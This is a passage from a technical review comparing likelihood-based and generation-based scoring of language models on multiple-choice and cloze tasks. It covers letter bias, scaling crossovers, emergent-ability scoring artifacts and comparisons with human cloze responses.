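| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Without the added opening, Llama 3.1 8B would have started its answer with one of the four letters on 9.5 percent of questions. Comparing the letters' probabilities still gave an accuracy of 63.1 percent, so their relative probabilities were informative even when the model wouldn't have written any of them first. The 9.5 percent only measures how often the top token was on the candidate list, so it isn't an agreement rate.

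The opening sometimes made a much larger difference. Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU rose from 33.9 to 72.1 percent with the opening, and to 70.2 percent with just an added instruction to answer only with one of the options. The opening also lowered some scores, such as Gemma 7B's on a test of moral decisions, which fell from 77.5 to 64.3 percent, although Cappelletti and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across models and datasets.

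They also compared label scoring with free written answers on three benchmarks, using other language models to identify the option chosen in each written answer. With the added opening, label scoring often matched or exceeded the accuracy of the written answers. The two methods could agree on average accuracy and still be right on different questions.

Another remedy is to block every token except the option labels. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes this method and mentions a fixed opening as a possible alternative. Blocking tokens forces the scores to agree by changing what the model writes, so it can't show which option the model would have chosen in a free reply.

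*MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, states that reading the first generated token and comparing label probabilities give identical results at temperature 0. This is true only when the most probable token is a label. The labels were consistently among GPT-4o's 20 most probable tokens, but a label ranked second would not be the first token generated.

### What is known about models from 2025 and 2026

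Published rates of agreement on individual multiple-choice questions come mostly from models from 2023 and 2024. The rates for Llama 2 and the first Mistral models are historical and are not a guide to current systems. The first-token method is still in use, however. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) instructs models to output only a letter, then analyses the scores of A, B, C and D instead of the generated text. *UQMIA* (2026) takes the highest-scoring letter at the first position as the answer from each of 20 instruction-tuned models.

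Newer models may also reason before they answer, even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) used a language model to sort replies to such prompts by whether they contained intermediate reasoning. On GSM8K, replies with reasoning were 5.9 points less accurate than replies to prompts that asked for reasoning. Replies without reasoning were 5.5 points less accurate than answers the researchers forced the model to give immediately.

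A score based on written replies can mix direct answers with answers given after reasoning, while a first-token score always measures the model before any reasoning. Reply length doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of reply. On HotpotQA, a test whose answers are names, a cut-off of 64 tokens found only 13 percent of the replies that contained reasoning. HotpotQA doesn't use lettered options, so its results identify a likely cause of disagreement between the scores but don't show how often it occurs on multiple-choice questions.

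### Reordered options and other small changes

A good score should not depend on whether the correct option is A or D. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

H = −(sum over answers *a* of P(*a*) log₂ P(*a*))

P(*a*) is the share of repeated runs in which the model chose answer *a*. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same answer, 1 if it splits its choices equally between two answers, and 2 if it splits them equally among four.

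| Model, instruction-tuned | Mismatch | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The written answers were more consistent for the three models with high mismatch rates, but not for Mistral, whose first token usually matched its written answer. The pattern was the same when the questions contained typing errors or swapped words. The researchers also tried PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for certain answer letters and removes it from the first-token probabilities. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the written answers still showed less letter bias than the corrected probabilities.

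A model that refuses a question every time is perfectly consistent, with an entropy of 0, but its answers aren't useful. In the earlier survey study, Wang and colleagues found lower entropy in Llama 2 7B's written answers than in its first-token answers (0.41 against 1.19 with the loosest instruction). Some of that consistency may have come from repeated refusals.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* found the opposite when it gave Llama 3.1 8B different personas, such as a woman or a migrant. Across personas, accuracy on 1,800 MMLU questions varied less with likelihood-based scoring (an average standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points) than with generation-based scoring (2.0 points).

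The two results are compatible. The options stayed in the same order across personas, so a fixed preference for one letter would not have made the likelihood score vary. The written answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which can add a little noise. The study also measured variation in accuracy, which can stay constant while individual answers change. Its result shows that the likelihood score was more stable, but not how often it matched the written answers.

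Letter preferences remain a serious problem in very small models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than two billion parameters. In one benchmark, HaluEval, the model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one, and the released version always lists the correct answer first. SmolLM2 135M scored 97.5 percent with label scoring in that order and 0.5 percent with the order reversed. With string scoring, where the model saw no list, it scored 47.6 percent, close to chance.

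The released version of one TruthfulQA task lists the correct answer first. Unless the evaluator shuffles the options, a model's bias toward answering A will raise its score on that task, and a bias toward another letter will lower it.

### No method was best for every model

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared five methods on questions about implied meaning. The questions cover seven subjects, including irony, metaphor, humour and deceit, with 20 to 40 items each. Besides label scoring, string scoring and free generation, the researchers used two other methods. One asks the model to rate each option from 1 to 5 and calculates the average rating from the probabilities:

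rating of option *o* = 1 × P(1 | *o*) + 2 × P(2 | *o*) + … + 5 × P(5 | *o*)

The other compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text, and selects the option whose embedding is most similar to the question's. The researchers sorted the freely written answers by hand, which avoids the errors of an extraction program.

Label scoring worked best for three of the four models: text-davinci-002, LLaMA-2 7B and FLAN-T5-XL. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free generation was slightly better, and even string scoring beat label scoring. The best method could also vary by subject. For text-davinci-002, label scoring, string scoring and generation each came first on some subjects. The choice of method seemed to matter less for the stronger models, although none was close to perfect.

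Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this lets researchers choose, even unintentionally, the method that best supports their conclusion. They suggest registering the analysis in advance. They also advise against the rating method, which took more computation without giving better results.

The choice of scoring method can reverse the measured effect of a change to a model. Abbas and colleagues tested quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Storing SmolLM2 1.7B's weights in 4 bits changed its accuracy on HaluEval by the following amounts.

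| Scoring method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| String, mean per token | +9.8 points |
| String, sum | +0.8 points |
| Label, options in released order | −13.6 points |
| Label, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

Across 64 such comparisons, the changes measured by string scoring and label scoring had a rank correlation of 0.10. Random variation would have limited the correlation to about 0.77 even if both methods had measured the same changes, so the two methods were measuring different changes. Both are likelihood-based, and the study didn't score written answers to these questions. A reported "likelihood score" is incomplete unless it names the method, because that choice can decide the result.

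### Agreement on rankings

Two scores can disagree on many questions and still put models in the same order, as the MMLU results of Lyu and colleagues show. The table compares each likelihood score with the written score for all ten models, using averages and rank correlations calculated from the paper's published figures.

| Comparison with written answers | Label scoring | String scoring |
|---|---|---|
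| Average agreement on questions | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Average difference in accuracy | −3.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Rank correlation across models | 0.77 | 0.96 |

String scoring matched fewer of the written answers than label scoring did, and its accuracy was further from theirs, but it ranked the models in almost the same order as the written answers did. Label scoring ranked the two Mistral models too low. String scoring might therefore be the better choice here for comparing models, but neither method is reliable for predicting which questions a model will answer correctly.

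The best evidence that the scores agree on rankings comes from *From Understanding to Generation*, which made multiple-choice versions of four benchmarks that normally require written answers. The evaluator compared the length-corrected likelihoods of the full answers without showing the model the list of options. A language model wrote plausible wrong answers for two of the benchmarks. For example, one question asked which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment. The correct answer was Norway, and the wrong ones were Germany, Italy and Poland.

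The researchers tested eight base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters at several points during training. They calculated two correlations with the written scores. The first, averaged over the models, measures whether a model's scores rise and fall together during training. The second compares how the scores rank the models. The table also includes the paper's simpler score, the total log probability of the correct answers.

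| Benchmark | Multiple choice, during training | Multiple choice, ranking | Correct answer only, during training | Correct answer only, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.19 | −0.43 |

Scores on the multiple-choice versions tracked scores on written answers well on all four benchmarks. Scoring only the correct answer worked for mathematics, where the scored text included the reasoning steps, but failed for facts and code. On TriviaQA, the probability of the correct answers fell during training while the written answers improved. A model's chance of writing the right answer depends on how that answer compares with the alternatives, and scoring only the correct answer ignores them.

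The multiple-choice versions also cut the average time needed to test one version of a model on code from 115 minutes to less than one, measured on three Pythia models. The researchers recommend the multiple-choice versions for monitoring a model during training, with occasional written tests as a check.

These correlations don't show that the methods agree on individual questions. Most abilities improve during training, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests measure different things. In the paper, multiple-choice scores on MMLU tracked written scores on TriviaQA about as well as TriviaQA's own multiple-choice version did, with correlations of 0.85 during training and 0.90 for model rankings, even though MMLU and TriviaQA contain different questions. Tests whose scores rise together can also rank models differently. Scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, had a correlation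 of 0.79 with written SQuAD scores during training, but the correlation between the two model rankings was −0.30.

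## Model size, training and the gap between the scores

Hu and Levy found that models often show more ability in the probabilities they give to plain text than in their answers to questions. In one later study, this gap shrinks as models grow, while in another it closes, then reverses and widens. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured different likelihoods.

### Task demands

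A young child who has the ability being tested may still fail a psychological test because she misunderstands the question or can't remember several facts at once. Psychologists call these extra challenges task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the idea to language models and distinguish task demands from difficulty. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while using word problems or pictures changes its task demands. They predicted that added demands would hurt weak models most, so the gap between a low-demand and a high-demand test of the same ability would shrink as models improved.

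One study tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. For two abilities, it compared having the model write an answer with choosing an answer by probability. For two others, it compared a question prompt with a direct prompt and scored both by probability.

| Ability | Higher demands | Lower demands | Does the gap depend on size? |
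|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the digits | Choose among listed answers | Yes (z = 2.631, p = 0.009) |
| Solving trick questions | Write the answer | Choose between the correct and the intuitive answer | No significant effect |
| Predicting the last word in LAMBADA | Question prompt | Direct prompt | Yes (t = 7.654, p = 0.005) |
| Judging grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (z = 1.995, p = 0.046) |

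The last column reports interaction tests, which check whether the effect of the method depends on model size. The z and t values give the interaction in standard errors, and p is the probability of a value at least that extreme if the effect did not depend on model size.

For the tests with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds. If *a* is the accuracy with lower demands and *b* the accuracy with higher demands, then:

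gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*b* / (1 − *b*))

On the log-odds scale, accuracies of 80 and 50 percent give a gap of 1.39, and accuracies of 96 and 90 percent give a gap of 0.98, although the difference in percentage points falls from 30 to 6. The log-odds gap doesn't have to shrink to zero as both scores approach 100 percent.

For LAMBADA, the question prompt consisted of "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?", the passage and then "Prediction:". Hu and Frank found that the missing word generally had a higher log probability after the direct prompt than after the question prompt, and that the difference was smaller in larger models. The models did not generate answers, so decoding and answer extraction cannot explain the gap.

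The same pattern appeared across ten training checkpoints of a single model, OLMo 7B. With the direct prompt, the log probability of the LAMBADA word soon levelled off at a high value, but with the question prompt it kept rising (interaction t = 24.41, p < 0.0001). In the digit task, accuracy rose faster early in training when the model chose an answer than when it wrote one (z = 2.639, p = 0.008). An evaluator who used only the high-demand tests would have noticed these abilities later.

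### Where the pattern failed

The trick questions have an intuitive answer that is wrong. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive price for the coat is $3, but the correct price is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answers. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but had a much stronger preference for unusual answers that were neither. Comparing only the correct and intuitive answers can therefore make a small model look better at reasoning than it is.

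In the Pythia family, the gap stayed roughly the same at every size. On grammar, it also changed little with size for OLMo, because neither family scored much above chance with the question prompt at any tested size. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia's short training may be the reason. Its models were trained on 207 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion or more for the OLMo, Gemma and Llama 2 models.

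Different chance scores may also explain part of the gap between writing and choosing for weak models. Random guessing gets about half the trick questions right when the model chooses between two answers, but almost none when it writes its own. The grammar and LAMBADA comparisons avoid this problem because chance is 50 percent with both grammar methods and the LAMBADA score is a log probability. But the grammar result is barely significant, and Hu and Frank tried only one question wording for each task.

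### A gap that reverses

Bondielli and colleagues compared prompted answers with the likelihood of statements on 95 models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, using 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. The language model gpt-oss-20b turned each question into one statement per option. For "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?", the statements would begin "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" and end with the different options. The likelihood score selects the statement with the lowest perplexity. For the prompted score, the tested model received the question with its lettered options and generated the letter of its answer by greedy decoding.

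Accuracy by statement likelihood rose slowly with model size and stayed within a fairly narrow range. Prompted accuracy rose steeply, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Small models often did much worse when prompted than when scored by statement likelihood, and large models did much better. Instruction tuning barely changed accuracy by statement likelihood, but prompting became the more accurate method at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models. This crossover came at larger sizes on SciQ than on OpenBookQA. Statement likelihood was already 65 to 85 percent accurate on SciQ, a set of science questions.

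Most models gave their two preferred statements nearly the same perplexity. Bondielli and colleagues interpret this as weak preference, but perplexity can make a strong preference look weak. Suppose two 20-token statements differ only in the last token, which has a probability of 0.40 in one and 0.10 in the other. The difference in log probability is 1.39, which averages to 0.069 per token. If the first statement has a perplexity of 10.0, the second has 10.7, although its last token is only a quarter as probable.

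A control experiment on 51 models, from 0.135 to 67 billion parameters, kept the question and all its options in the prompt and measured the likelihood of each option. This score rose with size much as prompted accuracy did. The two scores correlated at 0.54 across models, and their slopes did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). The slopes could still differ, and some correlation is expected because both scores improve with size. But the control does show that a likelihood score can improve steeply with size when the prompt includes the options.

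### Why one gap shrinks and the other grows

Up to the crossover, the two studies agree that the advantage of direct probabilities shrinks as models grow. However, their questions give the model different information. The LAMBADA question adds a task but almost no information, because it lists no candidates. A multiple-choice prompt also makes the task more demanding, but it shows the model which answers are permitted. A large model can use that list to compare the options, while a small one may be unable to. In statement ranking, the model does not see the competing options, because it processes each statement separately.

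Gu and colleagues saw a crossover in base models that they scored only by likelihood, so neither instruction tuning nor written answers are necessary for one. Early in the training of OLMo-7B-0424, MMLU scores were above chance with string scoring but not with label scoring, which shows the options. Label scores began to rise after about 400 billion training tokens and later overtook string scores. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 base models were near chance with label scoring but above chance with string scoring.

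Pasternak found a similar reversal in some of 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, again using only probabilities. The study tested whether models can identify which word a writer should emphasize. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Small models did better when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences. Several larger models did better when Pasternak showed them both sentences in a prompt and asked which was better, and Gemma 4 31B scored 91.7 and 95.3 percent on two versions of that question. Yes-or-no questions about one sentence at a time generally worked less well, which suggests that seeing both sentences helps.

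Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write emphasized words unprompted, so the emphasis distorts the sentence's probability. When the sentences are part of the question, the model doesn't have to produce them. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random punctuation, which is even rarer. Accuracy fell more with direct probabilities than with choice questions, and the number of cases in which a choice question was significantly better rose from five to twelve.

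*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". Question prompts scored higher than direct probabilities in nearly all models. The exceptions were a few of the smaller Flan-T5 models.

The type of task matters as well as model size. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared label scoring with string scoring on 22 models, without worked examples, in *Models Know Models Best*. The table gives average accuracy on six of their eight benchmarks.

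| Benchmark | Task | Label scoring | String scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | Continue a passage | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Complete a practical task | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | Resolve an ambiguous reference | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Showing lettered options helped with questions but hurt when the task was to continue a text. Lee and colleagues suggest that string scoring suits continuation tasks because these tasks resemble the models' training. Giving the models up to ten worked examples reduced the differences but often did not remove them. Bondielli and colleagues used only question datasets, including ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, all of which favour label scoring in these results. The crossover they found might come at much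 larger model sizes, or not at all, on a test like HellaSwag.

### What instruction tuning changes

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into the requested answer, and has less effect on the underlying probabilities. In the archer example, tuning that moved "arrow" ahead of "string" would correct the greedy answer but leave the likelihood result unchanged, since "arrow" is more probable than "interview" with or without the tuning.

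The main evidence is that base and tuned models have almost the same accuracy by statement likelihood. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because that accuracy also changes little when a model has many times more parameters, so it may miss real changes from tuning too. Tuning also can't change which answer a model selects under greedy decoding without changing its probabilities, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. The claim therefore has to be that tuning changes the probabilities after a question more than the probabilities of plain statements.

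Comparing a base model with its tuned version tests this more directly. Kauf and colleagues did this and found that instruction tuning can make the log probabilities of plain sentences less sensitive to plausibility. Mistral's base version also scored above chance on some question prompts, so tuning was not the only source of the ability to answer them.

Very small models show how much practice with the format matters. According to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), SmolLM2 scored above chance on lettered MMLU questions only after training on 6 trillion tokens. Instruction tuning clearly improved the scores of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on the same format. The developers of Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generated multiple-choice questions from web documents for its later training. Such questions teach the format but can also teach facts, so a higher score could come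 from either.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined a different kind of further training, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. At the positions where this training changed the next-token distribution most, the trained model's top token had already ranked first in the base model about 30 percent of the time. It had ranked in the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time with one training method and more than 90 percent with another. The training therefore mostly reordered tokens that were already likely. This fits Bondielli and colleagues' interpretation, but instruction tuning might work differently.

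Pretraining can produce a similar effect. In *daVinci-LLM* (2026), OLMo 2 7B scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5 3B by likelihood, but lower when the models write out their reasoning and answer. The paper links such reversals to large amounts of question-and-answer text in pretraining. A smaller model can therefore outscore a larger one on written answers if it was pretrained on more of this text.

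The statement experiment has other limits. Bondielli and colleagues checked about 900 of the items, and two language models rated 99 percent of the statements as keeping the original meaning. A model also classified the statements for an item as sharing one sentence pattern in 95 percent of cases. Differences in wording could still affect results for the remaining items. The study excluded models that reason before answering, so its crossover sizes may not apply to them. Bondielli and colleagues write that they also excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but their list includes both versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. In Pasternak's tests, two such models did worse than smaller ordinary models from the same families, especially on questions, so combining the two types could make the effect of size harder to see.

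### Ranking scientific hypotheses

In one experiment, small models scored by likelihood did better than a much larger model that answered a prompt. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) used 1,323 research papers from 12 fields. Each item gives a paper's background and research question, followed by its actual hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives. Seven open-weight models with about 1 to 20 billion parameters scored each hypothesis separately by its mean log probability per token. GPT-5 was instead given all 16 hypotheses together and ranked the five most plausible.

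| Method | Actual hypothesis ranked first | Actual hypothesis in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log probability, average of seven models | 33.1% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| Random choice | 6.3% | 31.3% |

The highest published figure, 53.1 percent, comes from Llama 3.2 1B scored by mean logit (the average of the tokens' raw values before the softmax) rather than by likelihood. Rajwal and colleagues selected this result after seeing all 14 combinations of model and scoring method, and they warn against reading it as an unbiased estimate. The mean logit can also change when the probabilities do not, because adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged. Averaged over the seven models, mean logit scoring reached 32.8 percent, about the same as ordinary likelihood.

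The paper also reports that GPT-5 ranked the actual hypothesis above an alternative in only 37.4 percent of pairs, which is below chance. In the 58.3 percent of papers where the actual hypothesis was missing from GPT-5's top five, the researchers placed it last, below ten alternatives that GPT-5 had not ranked either. Counting those unranked pairs as ties, with half credit for each, raises the figure to about 57 percent, slightly above chance.

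GPT-5 still did worse than the models scored by likelihood, but the experiment doesn't isolate the scoring method, because no model was scored both ways. The researchers tried only one prompt and one prompted model. Experts wrote the actual hypotheses, which may read better than the alternatives, and fluent text tends to have a higher likelihood. Bondielli and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same sentence pattern for all the options. A prior-corrected score would help separate writing quality from fit with the research question.

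Larger models did not do better when scored by likelihood. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest accuracy, 36.8 percent, and the 20-billion-parameter model had the lowest, 27.8 percent. The models also differ in training data and tokenizer, so this only loosely supports the finding that statement likelihood improves slowly with size.

### All-or-nothing scores and sudden gains

A scoring rule can also make gradual progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the choice of score.

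Suppose an answer has *L* tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, then:

accuracy = *pᴸ*

expected number of wrong tokens = *L* × (1 − *p*)

| Probability of each correct token | Accuracy, one-token answer | Accuracy, five-token answer | Expected wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
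| 0.90 | 90% | 59.0% | 0.5 |

Each time the per-token probability rises by 0.20, the number of wrong tokens falls by one, but accuracy on the five-token answer rises by 14 points the first time and 42 the second. Tokens in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy fell with answer length in roughly this way.

A small test set can make the jump look sharper. At *p* = 0.25, the model would get a five-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. They also got smooth curves from the same outputs when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers.

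Likelihood-based scoring can produce jumps too. If the correct option's share of the total probability of two options rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the item changes from a fail to a pass. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. One requires the correct option to have the highest probability, and the other requires the generated text to match the answer exactly.

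Answer length may have contributed to the gap in Hu and Frank's digit task, where a written answer could require several correct digits. It can't explain the steep prompted curve in Bondielli and colleagues' study, where the expected answer was a single letter and both methods were scored by accuracy.

Some people doubt that a smoother score is a better one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions whether counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic well. If the correct sum is 4,237, the answer 9,237 has one wrong digit but is off by 5,000, while 4,198 has three wrong digits and is off by 39.

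In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in performance that remained when they used continuous scores. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same collection of text and compared test results with training loss, the average negative log probability of the training tokens. Models with the same loss had about the same results, whatever their size. On MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability of the correct option, a continuous score, followed the same pattern.

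They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and its correct value, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. It began to improve before the threshold, but a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at identifying the right answer. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random, giving it a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.10 each. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it gives all four options 0.25, the score improves to 0.75, although its probabilities are still unrelated to which option is correct.

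The answer format may contribute to the MMLU threshold, since Gu and colleagues saw string scores above chance while label scores were still at chance. But Du and colleagues note that RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, improved smoothly from the start. They suggest the threshold comes from the difficulty of MMLU's questions, which require much broader knowledge.

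## Model probabilities compared with people's cloze answers

Most tests of language models accept one correct answer per item. But people who fill in the same blank often write different words, and psychologists measure how predictable a word is by the share of people who write it. Researchers have compared these shares with model probabilities to find out whether models predict what people write, and whether a model could replace the people.

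### How people's answers become probabilities

The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who write it in the blank:

cloze probability of *w* = (number of people who wrote *w*) / (number of people who answered)

For *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) showed online participants sentences with the last word missing and asked for the first word that came to mind. Each sentence received at least 100 usable answers. The researchers then corrected typing errors and merged variants by hand, so "bee hive" and "behive" both counted as "beehive".

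After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43 percent of people wrote "hive", 19 percent "swarm" and 9 percent "bee". After "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94 percent wrote "sour". Across the 619 German sentences in the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, the most common answer made up 46 percent of responses on average, ranging from 5 to 100 percent.

A cloze probability is a generation measure. Each person writes one word, much as one sampling run of a model produces one word, and the probability comes from counting these answers rather than from a next-token distribution. Counting also hides differences between people, since a score of 0.43 for "hive" could mean that everyone had a 43 percent chance of writing it, or that 43 percent of people were certain to write it and the rest were certain not to.

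### The limit on resolution

In a cloze test with 40 people, each answer adds 0.025 to a word's cloze probability, so the smallest value above 0 is 0.025. If a word's true probability is 0.01, there is a 67 percent chance that none of the 40 people will write it, and with 100 people the chance is still 37 percent. A model can give one word a probability of 0.001 and another 0.0001, but both would almost always score 0 in a cloze test. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) estimate that matching a model's precision would take millions of answers per context (*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*).

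Far fewer answers are enough to measure how much people disagree overall. In *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026) measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when everyone writes the same word. They called the entropy stable when each further answer changed its average by less than 0.005 bits. Ninety percent of the English sentences were stable by 81 answers, and 90 percent of the German ones by 111. The scores of rare words may still be inaccurate when the entropy is stable.

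### How model predictions differ from people's answers

Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, compared human answers to the 3,085 English sentences with predictions from GPT-2, RoBERTa and several Pythia models. They measured the probability of the first token of each human answer. The table shows the top five predictions for the sentence about bees.

| People | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | Pythia 160M | Pythia 2.8B |
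|---|---|---|---|---|
| hive (43%) | bee | swarm | swarm | swarm |
| swarm (19%) | swarm | bee | bee | bee |
| bee (9%) | hive | hive | new | h |
| nest (8%) | black | sting | pest | was |
| wasp (6%) | bad | spider | h | colony |

The "h" and "was" may be the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

The models usually gave people's answers too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. Splitting words into tokens can't explain this gap, because a word's first token is always at least as probable as the whole word. The difference in the task may explain some of it. As with plain LAMBADA passages, nothing in the text given to GPT-2 or Pythia indicated that only one word was missing, so "new" or "black" could begin a longer phrase.

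Pythia 160M also ordered the answers differently from people, ranking the most common human answer first only 28 percent of the time. Its 40 most probable tokens generally included no more than ten of the human answers. It tended to rank common answers too low and rare ones too high. Any two rankings that match only partly will show this pattern, so it isn't evidence of a specific bias toward rare words.

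Jacobs and colleagues also tested whether people and the model wrote different words with similar meanings. They grouped words by their internal representations in Pythia 160M, with separate groupings for answers given only by people, only by the model, and by both. The groups made from the model's answers fit the human-only answers poorly, with an average log-likelihood of −3.95, compared with −1.79 for the groups made from human answers. This result is weaker evidence than the probabilities and ranks, because a grouping normally best fits the kind of data it was made from and because these representations came from a model.

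Two models can agree closely with each other and still differ from people. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 between the probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, but only 0.425 between Pythia's probabilities and people's answers on the same sentences.

### Comparing sampled words with people's words

A fairer comparison uses the same procedure for both, by sampling words from the model and counting them. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, did this with the Provo Corpus, which has 55 English passages and about 40 human answers at each of 2,687 positions. They measured the total variation distance between the human shares *p* and the model shares *q*:

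distance = ½ × (sum over words *w* of |*p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)|)

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two lists have no word in common. Suppose 70 percent of people complete the archer sentence with "arrow", 20 percent with "bow" and 10 percent with "string". The invented model from earlier gives these words probabilities of 40, 10 and 15 percent, and gives the other 35 percent to words that nobody wrote. The distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.35) = 0.40.

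| Compared with people's answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Other people (two halves of the same group) | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.82 |

The answers from the two halves of the human group differ partly by chance, since each half has only about 20 answers per position. Both base models differed from people more than the halves differed from each other, and ChatGPT differed even more. GPT-2 matched people's answers least well where people disagreed with each other. Training it further on Provo passages didn't help, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch.

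In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained Mistral 7B Instruct on the full set of people's answers to each training context. On new passages, the model's distance from people's answers fell from 0.81 to 0.50, close to the 0.44 between two halves of the human group. Training on only the most common answer reduced the distance to 0.56. However, training on the full set made the model worse at questions with a single correct answer.

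Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues calculated the entropy of GPT-4o's responses to the same cloze items in two ways: from the log probabilities of its 20 most probable first tokens, and from 100 sampled answers. With one prompt, entropy on the English sentences was 0.40 bits below the human average by log probabilities and 1.06 bits above it by sampling. With another prompt, it was 1.54 bits below by log probabilities and 0.61 bits below by sampling. Sampling gave higher entropy with both prompts, partly because the log-probability calculation left out all but 20 tokens.

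The differences were even larger on individual sentences. After "The mother was against swearing, calling it a", 86.4 percent of people wrote "sin", while GPT-4o's most frequent answer made up 23 percent of its samples. After "The elite country club was luxurious and", GPT-4o wrote "exclusive" in 96 percent of samples, while the most common human answer, "expensive", made up 26 percent of human answers.

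### Predicting how long people read

Psychologists also use surprisal, a word's negative log probability, to predict reading times, because less predictable words take longer to read.

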